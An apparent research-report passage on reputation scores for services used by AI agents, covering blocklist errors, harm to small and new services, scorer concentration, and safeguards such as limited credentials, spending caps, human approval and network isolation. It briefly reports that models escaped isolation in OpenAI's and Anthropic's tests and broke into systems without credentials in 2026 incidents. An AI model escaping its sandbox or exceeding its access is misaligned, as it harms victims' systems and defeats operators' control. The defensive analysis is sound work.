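The ERC-8004 registry lets anyone attach a response to a piece of feedback. Reviewers can also revoke their own feedback, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. But the registry has no one to settle disputes, so each agent that reads an exchange has to judge for itself who is right.

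#### Harm to wrongly listed services

Errors may affect small services most. When Sinha and colleagues tested spam blocklists, Spamhaus flagged 0.6% of legitimate messages but 5.2% of the addresses that sent legitimate mail. SORBS flagged 9.5% and 26.9%, respectively. A few large servers sent most of the legitimate mail, so a list could treat most messages correctly and still block many small senders.

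However, the figures for senders are probably too high, because each spam message that the yardstick filter missed could add a sender wrongly counted as legitimate. The true gap may be much smaller, but a false-alarm rate that counts only messages or connections would not show it.

Coarse blocks also harm content and services that weren't the target. Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) points out that a DNS block can't single out one page or file. Stimson Center's *Understanding DNS Blocking* says that blocks on shared servers particularly threaten small businesses and charities, which often rely on such servers, especially in the Global South. *SAC127* adds that some domains provide services to other domains, so blocking one can break sites that are not on the blocklist. An agent might then fail at a task without trying to contact the blocked domain itself.

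A block can also apply far beyond the place it was meant for. TorrentFreak's *ICANN’s DNS Blocking Report Presents Three Key Recommendations* describes a copyright case against Quad9, a public DNS provider. The court's order gave no guidance on key technical questions, so Quad9 blocked the sites worldwide to avoid being held in contempt.

#### New services

A new service has no history, and estimates of how much suspicion that warrants differ widely. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites two. Akamai, which runs a large content delivery network, classified 20.1% of the newly registered domains in its data as malicious. Palo Alto Networks classified 70% of newly registered domains as malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work".

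If Akamai's figure is right, a rule that refused every new domain would block about four domains that Akamai did not consider malicious for every one it considered malicious. A new business would lose the agent customers it needed to build a record. Established competitors would benefit even if they were no safer.

Making entry harder is another way to screen newcomers, and it might do less harm. Nosyk and colleagues found that registration restrictions made a domain about 19% less likely to be malicious, which suggests they put off attackers more than legitimate buyers. *AgentValve* charges new sellers an entry fee for the same purpose, but the fee could also deter small, honest sellers. Agents could instead use new services only for work where a mistake would do little harm, so that honest newcomers could still earn a record.

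#### Concentration of power

If a few scorers dominate, one wrong listing could cut a business off from most agents on the same day. The scorers would also become attractive targets for hackers, governments and anyone who wants to harm a competitor. TorrentFreak quotes a 2023 open letter by Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who warned that systems built to block piracy and fraud could easily be adapted "to suppress internal dissent".

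Competition between scorers would reduce a central scorer's power, but existing lists overlap so little that switching between them is disruptive. Open registries don't reliably spread this power either. Xiong and colleagues found that one group of reviewers wrote most of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain. In *AgentValve*, trust in the network starts from designated trust roots, so whoever chooses them has much of the influence a central scorer would have.

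### Safeguards that don't judge the service

An operator can also limit what an agent can do, regardless of which services it contacts. The table compares four such measures with reputation scores as protection against the three dangers: a hostile service harming the agent, the agent leaking data, and the agent damaging somebody else's service.

| Measure | Hostile service harms the agent | Agent leaks data | Agent damages a service |
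|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation scores | Reduce contacts with known or recognisable threats | Help only if the recipient has a bad score | Don't help if the victim has a good score |
| Limited credentials | Limit what a misled agent can do | Limit what it can reach and therefore leak | Limit damage through its own accounts, but not break-ins |
| Spending caps | Limit financial loss | Don't help | Limit only harm that costs the agent money |
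| Human approval of irreversible acts | Can stop a misled agent before it acts | Can stop an obvious transfer, but not data hidden in an ordinary request | Can stop deletions and uploads that the control recognises |
| No live connection | Prevents contact | Prevents leaks over the network | Prevents contact |

Cutting an agent's network connection is the only measure that covers all three cases, but it rules out any task that needs the network. It also works only if the isolation is effective, and the isolation failed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

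Credentials allow more flexible limits. Tomašev and colleagues recommend restricting both which resources an agent can access and what it can do with them, for example by letting it read certain rows of a database but not change them. When it hands part of a task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires. These limits address the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with valid credentials into misusing them. They work even if the attacker's domain has a perfect reputation. But the models in the 2026 incidents broke into systems for which they had no credentials, so limiting the credentials they did have would not necessarily have protected the victims.

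Human approval works only if the agent asks rarely enough for people to keep paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting routine work proceed and asking for a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also describe a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over an outcome but takes the blame for it. Someone who approves hundreds of unfamiliar domains a day would be in roughly that position.

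### The case for reputation as one layer

Limits on credentials and spending reduce the harm from each successful attack, while a reputation list reduces the number of attacks that get that far. Suppose that an agent meets N hostile services a day, its list misses a share m of them, and its other limits cap the loss from each at C. The expected daily loss is then at most

N × m × C

With 10 hostile contacts, a miss rate of 35% and an invented cap of $20, the limit is $70. Without the list it would be $200, and without the cap there would be no limit. The list probably helps less than this, because careful attackers are more likely to get past it and, judging by the phishing data, can do most of the damage.

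The strongest reason to keep reputation scores is that they help against false information, which the other measures barely affect. An agent with no credentials, no money and no ability to change anything can still read a false page and report it as fact. Human approval wouldn't catch this, since reading a page is not irreversible. An offline agent avoids such pages but gives up current information. An agent needs some evidence about a source to decide whether to believe it, and the source's past conduct is part of that evidence, though it can mislead if the site has been compromised.

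Reputation scores also make human approval more practical by picking out the few contacts that a person should review. This use can tolerate some wrong scores, because a score affects how closely someone checks an action but doesn't decide by itself whether the action goes ahead.

Reputation lookups also have the advantage of needing very little computation, while stronger assurances, such as cryptographic proof that an agent did its work correctly, can be expensive. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good" that only wealthier users can afford. A cheap reputation list gives everyone some protection. CISA and its partners similarly recommend reputation filtering as one of several layers of defense against fast flux.

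The danger is that operators will relax the other limits because the list seems to be working. They can safely use a bad score to remove access, though some work will be lost. A good score is a much weaker reason to grant access to credentials, large payments or irreversible actions, since an attacker can buy a good reputation or rely on a platform's. Limits on these should stay the same however good the service's record is.
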